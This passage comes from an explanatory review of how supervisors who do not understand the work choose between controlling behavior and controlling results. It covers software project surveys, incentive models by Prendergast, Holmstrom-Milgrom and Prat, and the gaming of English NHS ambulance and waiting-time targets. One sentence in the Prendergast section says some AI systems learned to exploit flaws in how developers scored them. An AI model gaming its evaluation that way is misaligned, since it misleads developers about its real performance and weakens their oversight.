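Supervisors who do not know the work may still depend more on output control, relative to other kinds, even if they use the same amount of it. Suppose that a sponsor who used to program makes six checks a month on how the team works and six on what it has delivered. An accountant takes over, keeps the six checks on deliveries, and drops four of the others for lack of the training to understand them. The number of output checks is the same, but their share of all checks has risen from half to three quarters. The team will reasonably say that the new sponsor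 judges them by results.

This may help explain why the tests disagree. Eisenhardt put every store into one of two groups, so anything that made a salary less suitable made commission more likely. Kirsch measured each kind of control separately, so a sponsor could score low on behavior control without scoring high on output control. If ignorance mainly removes behavior control, only a measure like Eisenhardt's will show a move toward control by results.

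Even the share of results controls does not have to rise much, because other kinds of control can replace action controls. In the German firm that Flassak and colleagues surveyed, action controls had a smaller share among managers who saw and understood less of the work, and training and shared values made up most of the difference.

### Software studies since 2002

Later findings have been less clear-cut. Wiener and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of how people control software and other information systems projects, including 18 on why managers choose particular controls. One of those 18, a 2008 survey by Rustagi, King and Kirsch of 138 matched pairs in outsourced projects, found that clients relied less on formal control when they had technical knowledge, knew how to manage the relationship, or trusted their vendor.

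Formal control includes both behavior control and output control, so this gives some support to the idea that ignorant supervisors measure results more, but it could equally mean that they prescribe more of how the work is done. A company that has never bought software before may ask for a long list of deliverables, a detailed schedule of meetings and a compulsory development method because it does not know which it needs. An experienced buyer may be content with a short contract and a vendor it has reason to trust. Without separate figures for the two kinds of control, we can't tell which accounts for the difference.

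Liu and Wang (2014), in *User liaisons' perspective on behavior and outcome control in IT projects*, did separate them, and their results contradict both claims. They studied 63 completed projects from the point of view of user liaisons, the people who represent a system's future users. Liaisons with more IT experience used less behavior control and more output control.

This may be because experience is not the same as process knowledge. Someone can spend fifteen years using and ordering computer systems without learning how to build one. The result also makes sense if experience is a rough sign of knowledge. An experienced liaison knows which outputs are worth asking for and which deadlines are realistic, and may have learned that telling programmers how to program achieves very little. In Liu and Wang's data, output control by liaisons improved how well the project ran, while behavior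 control made no significant difference on its own, so experienced liaisons may have been choosing what worked.

If this is right, behavior control may rise with knowledge and then fall. A person who knows nothing about software has little basis for instructing programmers, and a person who knows a fair amount may instruct them often. Someone who knows a great deal may step back because they can set good targets and recognize a competent team. A straight line fitted to survey data could then rise or fall, depending on who was in the sample. This is a guess, but it would reconcile Liu and Wang with Kirsch without assuming that either survey was wrong.

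### Other reasons for choosing a kind of control

Most of these researchers worked out which control would suit the conditions and then tested whether managers used it. Haney calls this approach "inherently rational and prescriptive" and points out that managers may choose a control for other reasons, such as because it is familiar or because they want to impress their own manager.

The wish to impress a superior is close to the need for evidence that Ouchi and Maguire had tied to output control in 1975, but neither Eisenhardt nor Kirsch tested for that need. A client who knows little about software may also have a director who asks every month whether the project is on schedule. If that client relies on delivery dates, we can't tell from these surveys whether the reason is the client's ignorance or the director's question. To separate the two, a study would have to measure both and include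 some clients who know little but report to nobody.

A little evidence comes from a 2015 case study by Heumann and others, summarized by Wiener and colleagues and based on 30 interviews in a single project. Senior managers and project managers used the same kinds of control, even though senior managers are usually further from the details, but their styles differed. Complex work and concerns about legitimacy led the senior managers toward an enabling style, which means controlling people collaboratively and helping them deal with problems. When performance problems appeared or seemed likely, the senior managers temporarily became more coercive.

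Interest in control style has grown since then. Wiener, Cram and colleagues (2023), in *Control-style choices and performance impacts*, ask how senior managers with little time and limited knowledge of the project should exercise control, not only which kind they should use. Remus et al. found that style predicted people's task performance and job satisfaction better than the kind of control did. A supervisor who does not know the work can announce a deadline or ask the team what a sensible deadline would be. Both are output control, but asking lets the supervisor use some of the team's knowledge to set the target.

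A company's existing procedures often determine much of how a supervisor controls the work. Kirsch followed the 1996 survey with four case studies in *Portfolios of Control Modes and IS Project Management* (1997), and found that managers and users typically combine several kinds of control. They start with the organization's existing formal procedures, design new ones where those fall short, and add informal controls. A sponsor who inherits a system of monthly milestone reports will use output control from the first day, whatever they know about software. Their knowledge probably has more effect on which controls they add or stop using.

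Timing also gives supervisors a reason not to rely on final results alone. Haney notes that a manager who waits for the outcome may discover too late that the control has failed, whereas behavior control allows corrections along the way. This problem applies equally to supervisors who don't know the work, and may worry them more. A client who is spending two million dollars on a system and cannot judge the code has good reason to want some warning before the delivery date. As a compromise, the client can check intermediate results, such as whether the team has a working login page in April. But the client needs some knowledge, or advice from someone who has it, to tell whether that page means the hard parts are going well.

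Sihag and Rijsdijk combined results from 120 independent samples and found that output, behavior and clan control generally improve performance, and that each tends to make the others more effective. This suggests that a supervisor whose ignorance rules out behavior control also gets less out of output control. For instance, someone who knows why a milestone slipped can do more about it than someone who knows only that it slipped. The finding doesn't settle whether managers who measure more watch less, the question on which Eisenhardt disagreed with Ouchi and Maguire, because two kinds of control can work better together even if busy managers tend to use one in place of the other.

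Process knowledge can also change during a project. In a case study that Wiener and colleagues attribute to Mao and Zhang (2008), extensive participation by business experts and key users changed how much they could observe, how much they knew about information systems, and how well they could measure results. These changes made strong control of both kinds possible. After a year of working alongside the developers, someone who could at first judge only the delivery date may have firm views on how they should test the system.

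## 1991 to 2005: economic models of paying for results

The surveys recorded how supervisors controlled work, which may not have been the best way to control it. Economists instead write down what a supervisor and a worker each know and want, then calculate which kind of pay leaves them best off together. In the early model that Eisenhardt tested in shops, the supervisor's main problem was that they could not see the work. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, modeled a supervisor who can see whether people are busy but not whether they are doing the right things.

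### Why a supervisor who does not know the method may pay for results

Prendergast started from a failed prediction. In the textbook model, employers pay less for results when results depend more on luck, because workers dislike the risk and want extra pay for bearing it. In a common version, the worker's best share of each extra dollar of output is

share = 1 / (1 + r × k × σ²)

where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, k is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and σ² is the variance of the luck in measured output. If r and k are both 1, the worker should get half of each extra dollar when σ² is 1, but only a fifth when σ² is 4.

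Most of the studies that Prendergast collected did not find weaker incentives where risk was higher. Of 11 studies of executives' pay, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones, and five found no clear link. In all three studies of sharecroppers, who pay their rent as a share of the crop, the farmers kept a larger share where returns were riskier. Franchising counts as strong pay for results because the franchisee keeps most of what the outlet earns, whereas the manager of a company-owned outlet mostly gets a salary. Three of five studies of franchising found that companies franchised more in riskier conditions, and the other two found no link.

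In Prendergast's explanation, uncertainty also changes who makes the decisions. In the paper's example, a construction company has long experience in Canada and almost none in Armenia. Head office makes most of the decisions for Canadian projects, checks that the project manager carries them out, and pays the manager a salary with a small bonus. It doesn't know enough to do this in Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties their pay to the project's profit.

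A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this makes sense. One method of doing a job yields 100, and any other yields 40. The worker knows which method is right, and the supervisor picks the right one with probability p. If the supervisor prescribes a method, the expected yield is

100p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 60p

If the supervisor pays for results instead, the worker has a reason to use the right method. The job yields 100, less a cost c for measuring the result and compensating the worker for risk. Paying for results is better when

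100 − c > 40 + 60p, which means p < 1 − c/60

With c = 24, paying for results is better than prescribing when p is below 0.6. Paying for results gets a supervisor 76 whatever p is. Prescribing gets 94 if the supervisor would be right nine times in ten, but only 58 if right three times in ten. A supervisor who is right three times in ten but believes it is nine will prescribe, and will unknowingly get 18 less than by paying for results.

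Prendergast's model replaces the right and wrong methods with a range of values. The worker knows what each method is worth today, while the supervisor knows only the average and the spread. If two methods look equally good to the supervisor and their values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better one is worth on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than one picked at random. With three methods the gain is about 0.85σ. The gain from leaving the choice to the worker therefore rises with uncertainty and with the number of methods. The cost of measuring output stays the same, so above some level of uncertainty the gain exceeds it.

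### What the worker would do on a salary

This result depends on a few assumptions. Both sides are indifferent to risk, which removes the textbook reason for avoiding pay for results. Output costs more to measure than effort does. The worker has a favorite method, and the supervisor doesn't know which it is.

If the worker had no favorite method, the supervisor would not need to measure output. The supervisor could pay a salary, check that the worker was busy, and let the worker choose the method. In the invented numbers, let q be the probability that a salaried worker chooses the right method. Letting this worker choose yields 40 + 60q, which is 94 if q is 0.9. That is more than the 76 from paying for results, however little the supervisor knows. Prendergast similarly finds that if workers' favorites are more often the right choice, it takes more uncertainty to justify paying for output.

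Clan control can be seen as a way to raise q, which reduces the need to pay for results. When c = 24, a supervisor should pay for results only if p and q are both below 0.6.

The supervisor could also ask the worker how to do the job. In Prendergast's version of this, the worker proposes two methods, the worker's own favorite and the one best for the employer, and the supervisor picks one at random. Asking makes prescribing a method more attractive, but with enough uncertainty, paying for output is still better.

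### Tests of Prendergast's prediction

Researchers can rarely observe how much freedom a worker has, so most of the evidence is indirect. Prendergast lists eight studies of whether companies franchise more when outlets are harder to monitor, for example because they are rural or far from headquarters, and all eight found that they do. This supports the idea that companies pay for results when they can't supervise directly. But distance makes it harder to see what workers do without reducing a company's knowledge of how the work is done. A burger chain may franchise an outlet 300 miles away even though it knows exactly how to cook its burgers.

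A 1992 study of franchising by Francine Lafontaine comes closer. If uncertainty works by making companies delegate, it should affect whether they franchise an outlet but not the terms they then offer franchisees. Lafontaine found that companies franchised more where the risk of bankruptcy was higher. The royalty franchisees paid fell slightly with risk, but the estimate was too weak to distinguish from zero (a t-statistic of 1.4). Prendergast reasonably takes this as support for the model, although a single weak estimate can't rule out a link. A lower royalty also leaves the franchisee with more of the sales, so if the fall is real, it goes against the textbook prediction too.

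Prendergast also cites a 1971 study by C. H. Hanumantha Rao of farmers in Andhra Pradesh, India. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and so keep all the gains and losses from their own decisions. Rao argued that this was because tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. They could change how much land they planted when relative prices changed, whereas the soil that suited rice was usually unsuitable for anything else. This is the paper's best evidence that discretion is what matters, though rice and tobacco also differ in other ways.

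*The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* later collected studies from many settings that found the same general pattern. Workers were less likely to have formal incentives when supervisors had authority over their actions. This fits Prendergast's account, in which companies either direct people or pay them for results. The studies don't show why some supervisors gave up their authority, though it may have been for lack of time.

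*Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, by Corgnet and Hernán-González, found the textbook effect in the laboratory. Participants acted as employers and workers, and employers raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay when output was a noisier sign of effort. Unexpectedly, workers produced substantially more in the noisy setting, despite their weaker incentives. The textbook effect is compatible with Prendergast's argument, which is only that another effect of uncertainty can outweigh the cost of risk. Noise in the link between effort and output is also different from not knowing which task a worker should do.

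The main weakness of the field evidence is that it doesn't measure what the supervisor knows. Volatile profits and high bankruptcy rates are rough substitutes, because a company may understand the restaurant business perfectly well even though many outlets fail. Prendergast's model gives a good reason why ignorance might lead a supervisor to pay for results, but most of the evidence is about uncertainty or distance.

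### What an incomplete measure costs

So far, the cost c has covered everything that can go wrong with paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why c can be large. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, classes such cases as "get what you pay for" problems.

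George Baker found a way to quantify the loss. According to *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007), Baker showed in 2002 that the angle between two arrows can describe how well a measure matches the employer's interests. One arrow represents what each task is worth, and the other represents how much each task moves the measure.

A shoe clerk with two tasks, selling and giving honest advice about fit, can serve as an example. The calculation needs these symbols:

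- e₁ and e₂ are the clerk's effort on selling and on advice, counted from what the clerk would do on a fixed wage. A negative number means that the clerk does less than that.
- v₁ and v₂ are what one unit of effort on each task is worth to the shop. Both are 1.
- m₁ and m₂ are how much one unit of effort on each task raises the measure.
- b is the bonus for each unit of the measure.
- ½(e₁² + e₂²) is the cost of the effort to the clerk. It is quadratic, so each further step away from the clerk's usual effort costs more than the last.

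The clerk is indifferent to risk. The surplus is the value of the work minus its cost to the clerk, and a fixed salary can divide it between clerk and shop in any way they like. If the shop could simply choose the clerk's effort, it would maximize

e₁ + e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²)

The best choice is one unit of each, which gives a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1.

A clerk on a bonus will instead maximize b(m₁e₁ + m₂e₂) − ½(e₁² + e₂²), and so will choose e₁ = bm₁ and e₂ = bm₂. Putting these efforts into the surplus gives

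b(v₁m₁ + v₂m₂) − ½b²(m₁² + m₂²)

The bonus that makes this as large as possible is

b = (v₁m₁ + v₂m₂) / (m₁² + m₂²)

and the surplus is then

(v₁m₁ + v₂m₂)² / 2(m₁² + m₂²)

Dividing this by the best possible surplus, ½(v₁² + v₂²), gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows (v₁, v₂) and (m₁, m₂). The shop loses nothing if the arrows point the same way, but the measure is useless if they are at right angles.

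| Measure (m₁, m₂) | Best bonus b | Effort on selling and advice | Angle θ | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0° | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 45° | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 72° | 0.1 |

A measure that counts only selling captures half of the best surplus. The last row is more realistic for a shoe shop, where honest advice can lose a sale and a sales bonus therefore rewards the clerk for neglecting it. Even with the best possible bonus, the shop captures only a tenth of the surplus. (If the clerk always gave at least the usual amount of advice, the shop could still get half.)

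The owner has to know that advice lowers sales to get even that tenth. An owner who thinks advice does not affect sales will treat the measure as (1, 0) and set the bonus at 1. The clerk will respond with efforts of 1 and −0.5, which are worth 0.5 to the shop and cost the clerk 0.625. The surplus is −0.125, so a fixed wage would have been better. An owner who can read a sales total without knowing the trade may still need to know the trade to decide how much to pay for sales.

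Thiele's own model also assumes that workers can't pay the employer anything, even if they expect to earn it back in bonuses. This assumption, which the calculation above leaves out, halves the best bonus and the employer's profit from it.

### When a fixed wage is better

More effort on selling doesn't make it harder for the clerk to give advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume instead that a worker's tasks compete for the same limited attention. In that case, it can be better to ignore even a reliable measure.

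They apply this to home remodeling. The homeowner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose a builder on a fixed fee is happy to work ten hours and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and detail. If the job's value is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on detail, five hours of each gives 25. With even a small bonus for speed, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on detail. The builder may now work 12 hours, but spends them all on speed, so the job is worth nothing.

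Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this situation is a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the unmeasured task is essential and that the builder will do some work without a bonus. The case for a fixed fee is weaker if doing one task well makes the other easier. For example, if a teacher who explains fractions well finds it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus for basic skills can improve both.

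Someone still has to decide that the builder should spend five hours on each task. In the model, the builder follows the homeowner's instructions, but a homeowner who knows nothing about building can't give useful ones. The fixed fee then works only if the builder knows the right way to divide the hours and is willing to follow it, so the homeowner depends on the builder's training and goodwill. This is close to clan control and differs from Prendergast's answer to ignorance.

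The evidence for the model is suggestive. Home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, but commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom say that remodeling contracts could also lack these rewards because homeowners often change the design halfway through.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's research on companies that make electronic components. The difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force instead of relying on independent representatives. This fits the model if companies also want goodwill from customers, which is even harder to measure. Fast-food chains fit the model too. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned outlets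 typically had no explicit incentives. But Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining patterns that other researchers had already found, which is easier than predicting new ones.

Employers who want to keep a bonus can divide the job differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers do best when they give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. A shoe shop could pay commission to the person who sells the shoes and a salary to the person who measures customers' feet.

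### When ignorance also spoils the measure

Prendergast recognized that the case for paying for results depends on measuring them well. The model's conclusion holds if workers can distort the measure equally easily in all settings, but it can reverse if distortion is easier in the uncertain ones, where supervisors know least.

Prendergast's example is a surgeon whose pay depends on how many patients die. The surgeon can improve the figures by avoiding risky patients. Other surgeons would probably notice this with appendectomies, because they know what a normal case looks like. The surgeon is less likely to be caught when the surgery is experimental, because there are few standards to compare against.

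In the earlier invented example, a supervisor with p = 0.2 gets 52 by prescribing a method, so paying for results is better as long as c is below 48. It is much better if c stays at 24. But the ignorance that makes p low may also let the worker fiddle the figures. If that raises c to 50, the supervisor does better by prescribing a method, even though it will be the wrong one four times out of five.

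This is why Prendergast expects pay for results to rise with uncertainty in sharecropping and franchising, which have good measures of results, but not in exploratory surgery. Many public services also lack good measures, and their staff found ways to meet government targets without doing the job better. Similarly, some AI systems later learned to exploit flaws in how developers scored them.

### How watching can make an expert conform

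The models so far include the cost of watching people but assume that watching does no other harm. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that watching an expert can make the expert's decisions worse, even if it costs nothing. Prat assumed that the expert cares only about appearing capable, and compared a supervisor who sees only whether a decision turned out well with one who also sees the decision.

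Prat's numerical example can be told as a story about a fund manager who has to bet on whether a share will rise or fall. Both are equally likely. Half of all managers are good, but neither the manager nor the investor knows whether this one is. A bad manager's hunch is right half the time. A good manager's hunch is always right before a rise, but only half the time before a fall. Across all managers, hunches are right three-quarters of the time before a rise and half the time before a fall, or five times in eight overall.

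An investor who sees only whether the bet succeeded will raise their estimate of the probability that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5 after a success and lower it to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat's text gives 2/5 for a failure, but the assumptions imply 1/3.) The manager therefore wants the bet to succeed and follows the hunch, which succeeds five times in eight.

Now let the investor see the bet too. If managers followed their hunches, the investor would judge them like this:

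| Manager's bet | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 2/3 likely to be good | 1/2 likely to be good |
| Fall | Certainly bad | 1/2 likely to be good |

Betting on a rise is never worse for the manager's reputation and may be much better, so a manager who suspects the share will fall still bets on a rise. Once every manager does this, the bets succeed only half the time, and the investor learns nothing about which managers are good.

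Watching doesn't always have this effect. Let G₁ and B₁ be the chances that a good and a bad manager have a "rise" hunch before a rise, with A₁ as the average over all managers, and let G₀, B₀ and A₀ be the same chances before a fall. If rises and falls are equally likely and a "rise" hunch is the better sign of ability, Prat's condition for watching to be harmless is

(G₁ − B₁) / A₁ ≤ (B₀ − G₀) / A₀

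Watching does harm when one choice looks much cleverer than the other, as in the example, where the left side is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and the right side is zero. If good managers had a false "rise" hunch before only a quarter of falls, the right side would be 0.25/0.375, also 2/3. Managers would then follow their hunches even with the investor watching, and the investor would learn more about them.

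This applies when a supervisor, like Prat's investor, can't tell which choice is right but has an idea of which one an able worker would make. The shop owner at the showing may be in the same position. If the owner thinks that good buyers spot daring new styles, a buyer who wants to keep the job may order daring styles against their own judgement. The owner would then do better to stay at home and look at the sales figures, even if attending were free.

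Prat cites evidence from Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who found in 1992 that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds with the money they had in shares. This is surprising, because professionals monitor pension funds, while mutual funds have many small investors who mostly look at yearly returns. One explanation they suggested was that close monitoring itself causes the problem, since pension fund managers have to explain their strategies to the people who hire them. The comparison is consistent with Prat's model but is hardly a test of it, because the two kinds of fund differ in many ways besides how closely clients monitor them.

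Prat also assumes that the result is always visible. When Prat relaxes this assumption, letting people see the decision becomes safer the more likely they are to see the result. Before the result is known, an expert can gain by making the choice that looks clever, because it has not yet had a chance to fail. This would be a reason to keep a decision private until its effects appear, and Prat notes that all of the more than 30 countries with open government codes allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Where results take decades, as in Ouchi's research laboratory, a director who watches closely before any results appear may get a lot of fashionable research.

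*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that Prat's model leaves out effort. In older models, people work harder to build a reputation when their employer sees more. A fund manager whom nobody watches may follow their hunches more honestly but spend less time forming them, and Prat's model can't show which effect is larger.

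## 1994 to 2009: targets and audits in public services

Health ministers answer to voters for operations they could not perform or judge, and education ministers are in much the same position with lessons. They have no figure like a store's sales total to show voters, so they have to find something else to count or check. In the 1990s, a historian and a professor of accounting each tried to explain why officials count and check so much.

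### Figures for outsiders who distrust the experts

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to figures and fixed rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. At first the engineers had wide freedom to estimate both. Then railroads, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked their estimates, and the Corps adopted increasingly detailed rules for pricing benefits such as a prevented flood. French state engineers also made economic calculations, but their status was secure enough to let them rely more on their own judgement.

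The American engineers knew how to build dams, but they needed the calculations because their critics had no reason to take their word for what a dam was worth. Porter suggests where the need for evidence in the 1975 department store survey may have come from. On this account, the relevant ignorance is the audience's, and it leads to figures only when the audience also distrusts the experts.

A minister who knows nothing about surgery but trusts surgeons can leave them alone. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that until 1979 British governments had very little interest in measuring public services from outside, because they assumed that professionals cared only about the people they served. Ministers in those governments probably understood medicine no better than the ministers who later set hundreds of targets.

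### Checking the records of the work

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a different response in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where auditors often could not judge the work itself. They instead checked whether the organization had a system for controlling quality and whether its records showed that staff used it.

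An auditor visiting a school may not be able to tell good mathematics teaching from bad, but can still check that every teacher has filed a lesson plan and that the head teacher has signed a form after observing each one. Staff then have a reason to produce good records, which takes time they could spend on teaching. The records may improve while the lessons stay the same, or teachers may start giving the kind of lesson that is easy to document.

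Lesson plans and signed forms are records of conduct, so auditing them is closer to behavior control than to output control. If Power is right, supervisors who do not know the work can either count results or check that somebody followed a procedure. But Power argued mainly from examples and did not measure how far auditors had moved from checking work to checking records.

### Star ratings in the English health service

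From 2001 to 2005, the government in England rated each National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust, an organization running one or more hospitals, from zero to three stars every year. The ratings depended on about 50 targets and indicators, and most heavily on a few key targets such as waiting times. Twelve trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production planning.

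The governments of Wales and Scotland, which took over their own health services in 1999, also set waiting time targets. But they did not publish hospital rankings, and failing hospitals could receive extra money. They stopped publishing league tables of schools' exam results, while England kept publishing them. Welsh and Scottish ministers were presumably no better than ministers in London at judging an operation or a lesson, so ignorance alone can't explain why England relied so much more on published results.

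Bevan and Hamblin mention a possible explanation from Hood, that England's size puts more distance between the government and the people who run public services. In Wales and Scotland, the political and professional elites are smaller and overlap more. This fits Porter's argument that figures replace personal trust, but comparing three countries can't rule out other explanations, such as party politics.

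An experiment in Wisconsin by Judith Hibbard and colleagues also suggests that the outside audience matters. Some hospitals appeared in a public report on their quality, others received their results privately, and the rest received nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly more effort to improve than either other group. Patients didn't move to the better hospitals, and managers hadn't expected them to. Managers of the hospitals with poor results acted because they worried about their reputation.

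### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 2000–01, before ambulance services received star ratings, three of 32 met this target. In 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. Wales started with the same target but lowered it to 65 and then 60 percent as its service kept missing it. From 2004, Scotland also reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time.

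The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate for the English health service, examined the distribution of recorded response times. Where staff recorded times honestly, the number of responses fell unevenly as times got longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. Other services recorded more responses than expected just before eight minutes and fewer than expected just after. Some had only a small step at eight minutes, but at least one had a large spike. In about a third of the services, staff had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to bring them under the limit.

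To test whether a break was larger than chance would produce, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00. They extended the line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the records. If the line predicts 120 calls and the records contain 50, staff have probably moved many of the missing 70. The true shortfall may be smaller than 70, because any calls that staff moved into the previous minute also raise the fitted line.

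One service's recorded times had spikes at every whole minute because its staff wrote many of the times by hand and rounded them. Someone who looked only at the eight-minute spike would have accused these staff of cheating.

The inspectors estimated that corrections to recorded times improved a service's performance by at most 6 percent, whereas performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin reasonably conclude that ambulances got faster. However, the estimate covers only altered times. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they put in category A. That category made up less than 10 percent of emergency calls in some services and more than 50 percent in others.

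Reclassifying calls can greatly change a service's result. A service that reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time scores 70 percent and misses the target. If staff move 70 of the late calls to a less urgent category, the score becomes 700 of 930, or just over 75 percent, and the service meets the target without any ambulance arriving sooner. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues did this, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

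The corrections continued after they were discovered. The inspectors had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but up to three years later, between April 2005 and July 2006, its control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls.

The eight-minute limit had some medical basis. A study of cardiac arrests in Scotland found that 6 percent of the patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would raise survival to between 8 and 10 percent. This is a reason to arrive as early as possible, but it does not show that arriving at 7:59 is much better than arriving at 8:01. Category A also includes many conditions besides cardiac arrest. Senedd Research's *Achieving emergency ambulance response targets in Wales* quotes a review of the Welsh service that found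 "little clinical evidence" for applying the same limit to all of them.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

A second key target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. In 2002, 23 percent of patients stayed longer than that. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 percent did, even though more people were using the departments.

In 2004–05, official figures put 96 percent of patients within the limit, but only 77 percent of those who answered a survey said they had been. Some of the gap may be because patients misremembered or counted time that the hospital did not. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

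Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals met the target without improving their normal service. Some brought in extra staff or canceled operations while the government measured their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which made those ambulances unavailable for other calls. A related target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

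These reports came from surveys, inspections and individual cases, so they don't show how common each practice was. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target in data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted.

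### Waits for planned operations in England and Scotland

The best evidence in favor of the targets concerns waits for planned operations. England cut the maximum wait in stages from 18 months in 2001 to six months by the end of 2005. Hospital managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Scotland, which had run much the same health policy as England until 1999, had no comparable penalties.

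*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in England and Scotland. It subtracted the Scottish change from the English one to remove the effect of anything that affected both countries. By this measure, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which nine in ten patients do not exceed, by 55 days. An earlier paper, *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), had found about 60 percent fewer people on the list waiting more than a year.

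The published coefficients imply that the estimated 13-day effect combines a fall of between four and five days in the average wait in England with a rise of about eight days in Scotland. Most of the effect therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would have risen as Scottish ones did without the targets. This assumption has some support, because trends in the two countries were similar before the targets, and waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a pattern like Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and, according to Propper and colleagues, also found that targets reduced waits.

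Propper and colleagues then checked whether English hospitals had achieved this at the expense of other patients:

- Hospitals could have treated fewer people, but planned admissions rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland.
- They could have neglected emergency patients or sent people home too early. Neither the number of emergency admissions nor the length of stay changed detectably.
- They could have treated people who had waited longest ahead of sicker ones. The researchers found no sign that more patients arrived with complications. They couldn't draw a conclusion about urgent cases, because the two countries were already diverging before the targets.
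- Care could have become worse. Relative to Scotland, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.33 percentage points among all patients and by 2.1 points among heart attack patients.

Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent. They could suspend patients they considered unready for treatment or remove patients from the list, and neither group counted toward the target. For each additional percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the limit, a hospital suspended about 2 percent more patients, removed nearly 3 percent more, and admitted just under 1 percent more.

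Propper and colleagues could not see what happened to the people whom hospitals suspended or removed from the waiting list. Their measures of quality covered only patients who received treatment, so they left out anyone who came off the list and never had the operation. The measures were also mostly death rates. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. This would not have changed any of the figures that Propper and colleagues checked, which is a reason to read "no evidence of harm" narrowly.

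### How gaming shows in data

When staff manipulate figures to meet a limit, too many cases tend to fall just inside it. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, tested for this in four hospitals with a six-hour limit. For one of their two tests, they took all patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes. If staff record times accurately, about 10 percent of these patients should have a stay of exactly 360 minutes, the last minute within the limit. At one hospital the share reached 24 percent.

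The second test measures the height of the spike at the limit:

height = a − (b + c) / 2

Here a is the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit, and b and c are the percentages who left in the 15-minute periods just before and just after that. If a is 9, b is 4 and c is 2, the height of the spike is 6. By 2012, the height was about 4 at three of the hospitals and over 8 at the fourth, although almost none of them had a spike in 2009.

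A spike doesn't prove that anyone falsified a time. One also appears when doctors hurry to finish with a patient at three hours and fifty minutes, or when staff let an easy case wait because there is still time. Soviet factory managers also avoided beating their targets by much, because planners would have raised the next year's target.

Performance may also decline on work that counts for less, as the several-task model of pay for results predicts. In 2001–02, 18 English ambulance services met the standard for reaching less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes, a standard that had little influence on their star ratings. Only 11 met it in 2003–04, and the number fell to seven after the government dropped the standard in 2004. An increase in calls could also have caused this, so such a decline is a reason to investigate but does not prove gaming.

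Gaming can also make an organization's own figures differ from a measure it does not control, such as the survey of emergency patients. Bevan and Hamblin suggest comparing ambulance response times with how often crews restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest. If recorded times improve a great deal but crews do not restart hearts much more often, the times may be wrong.

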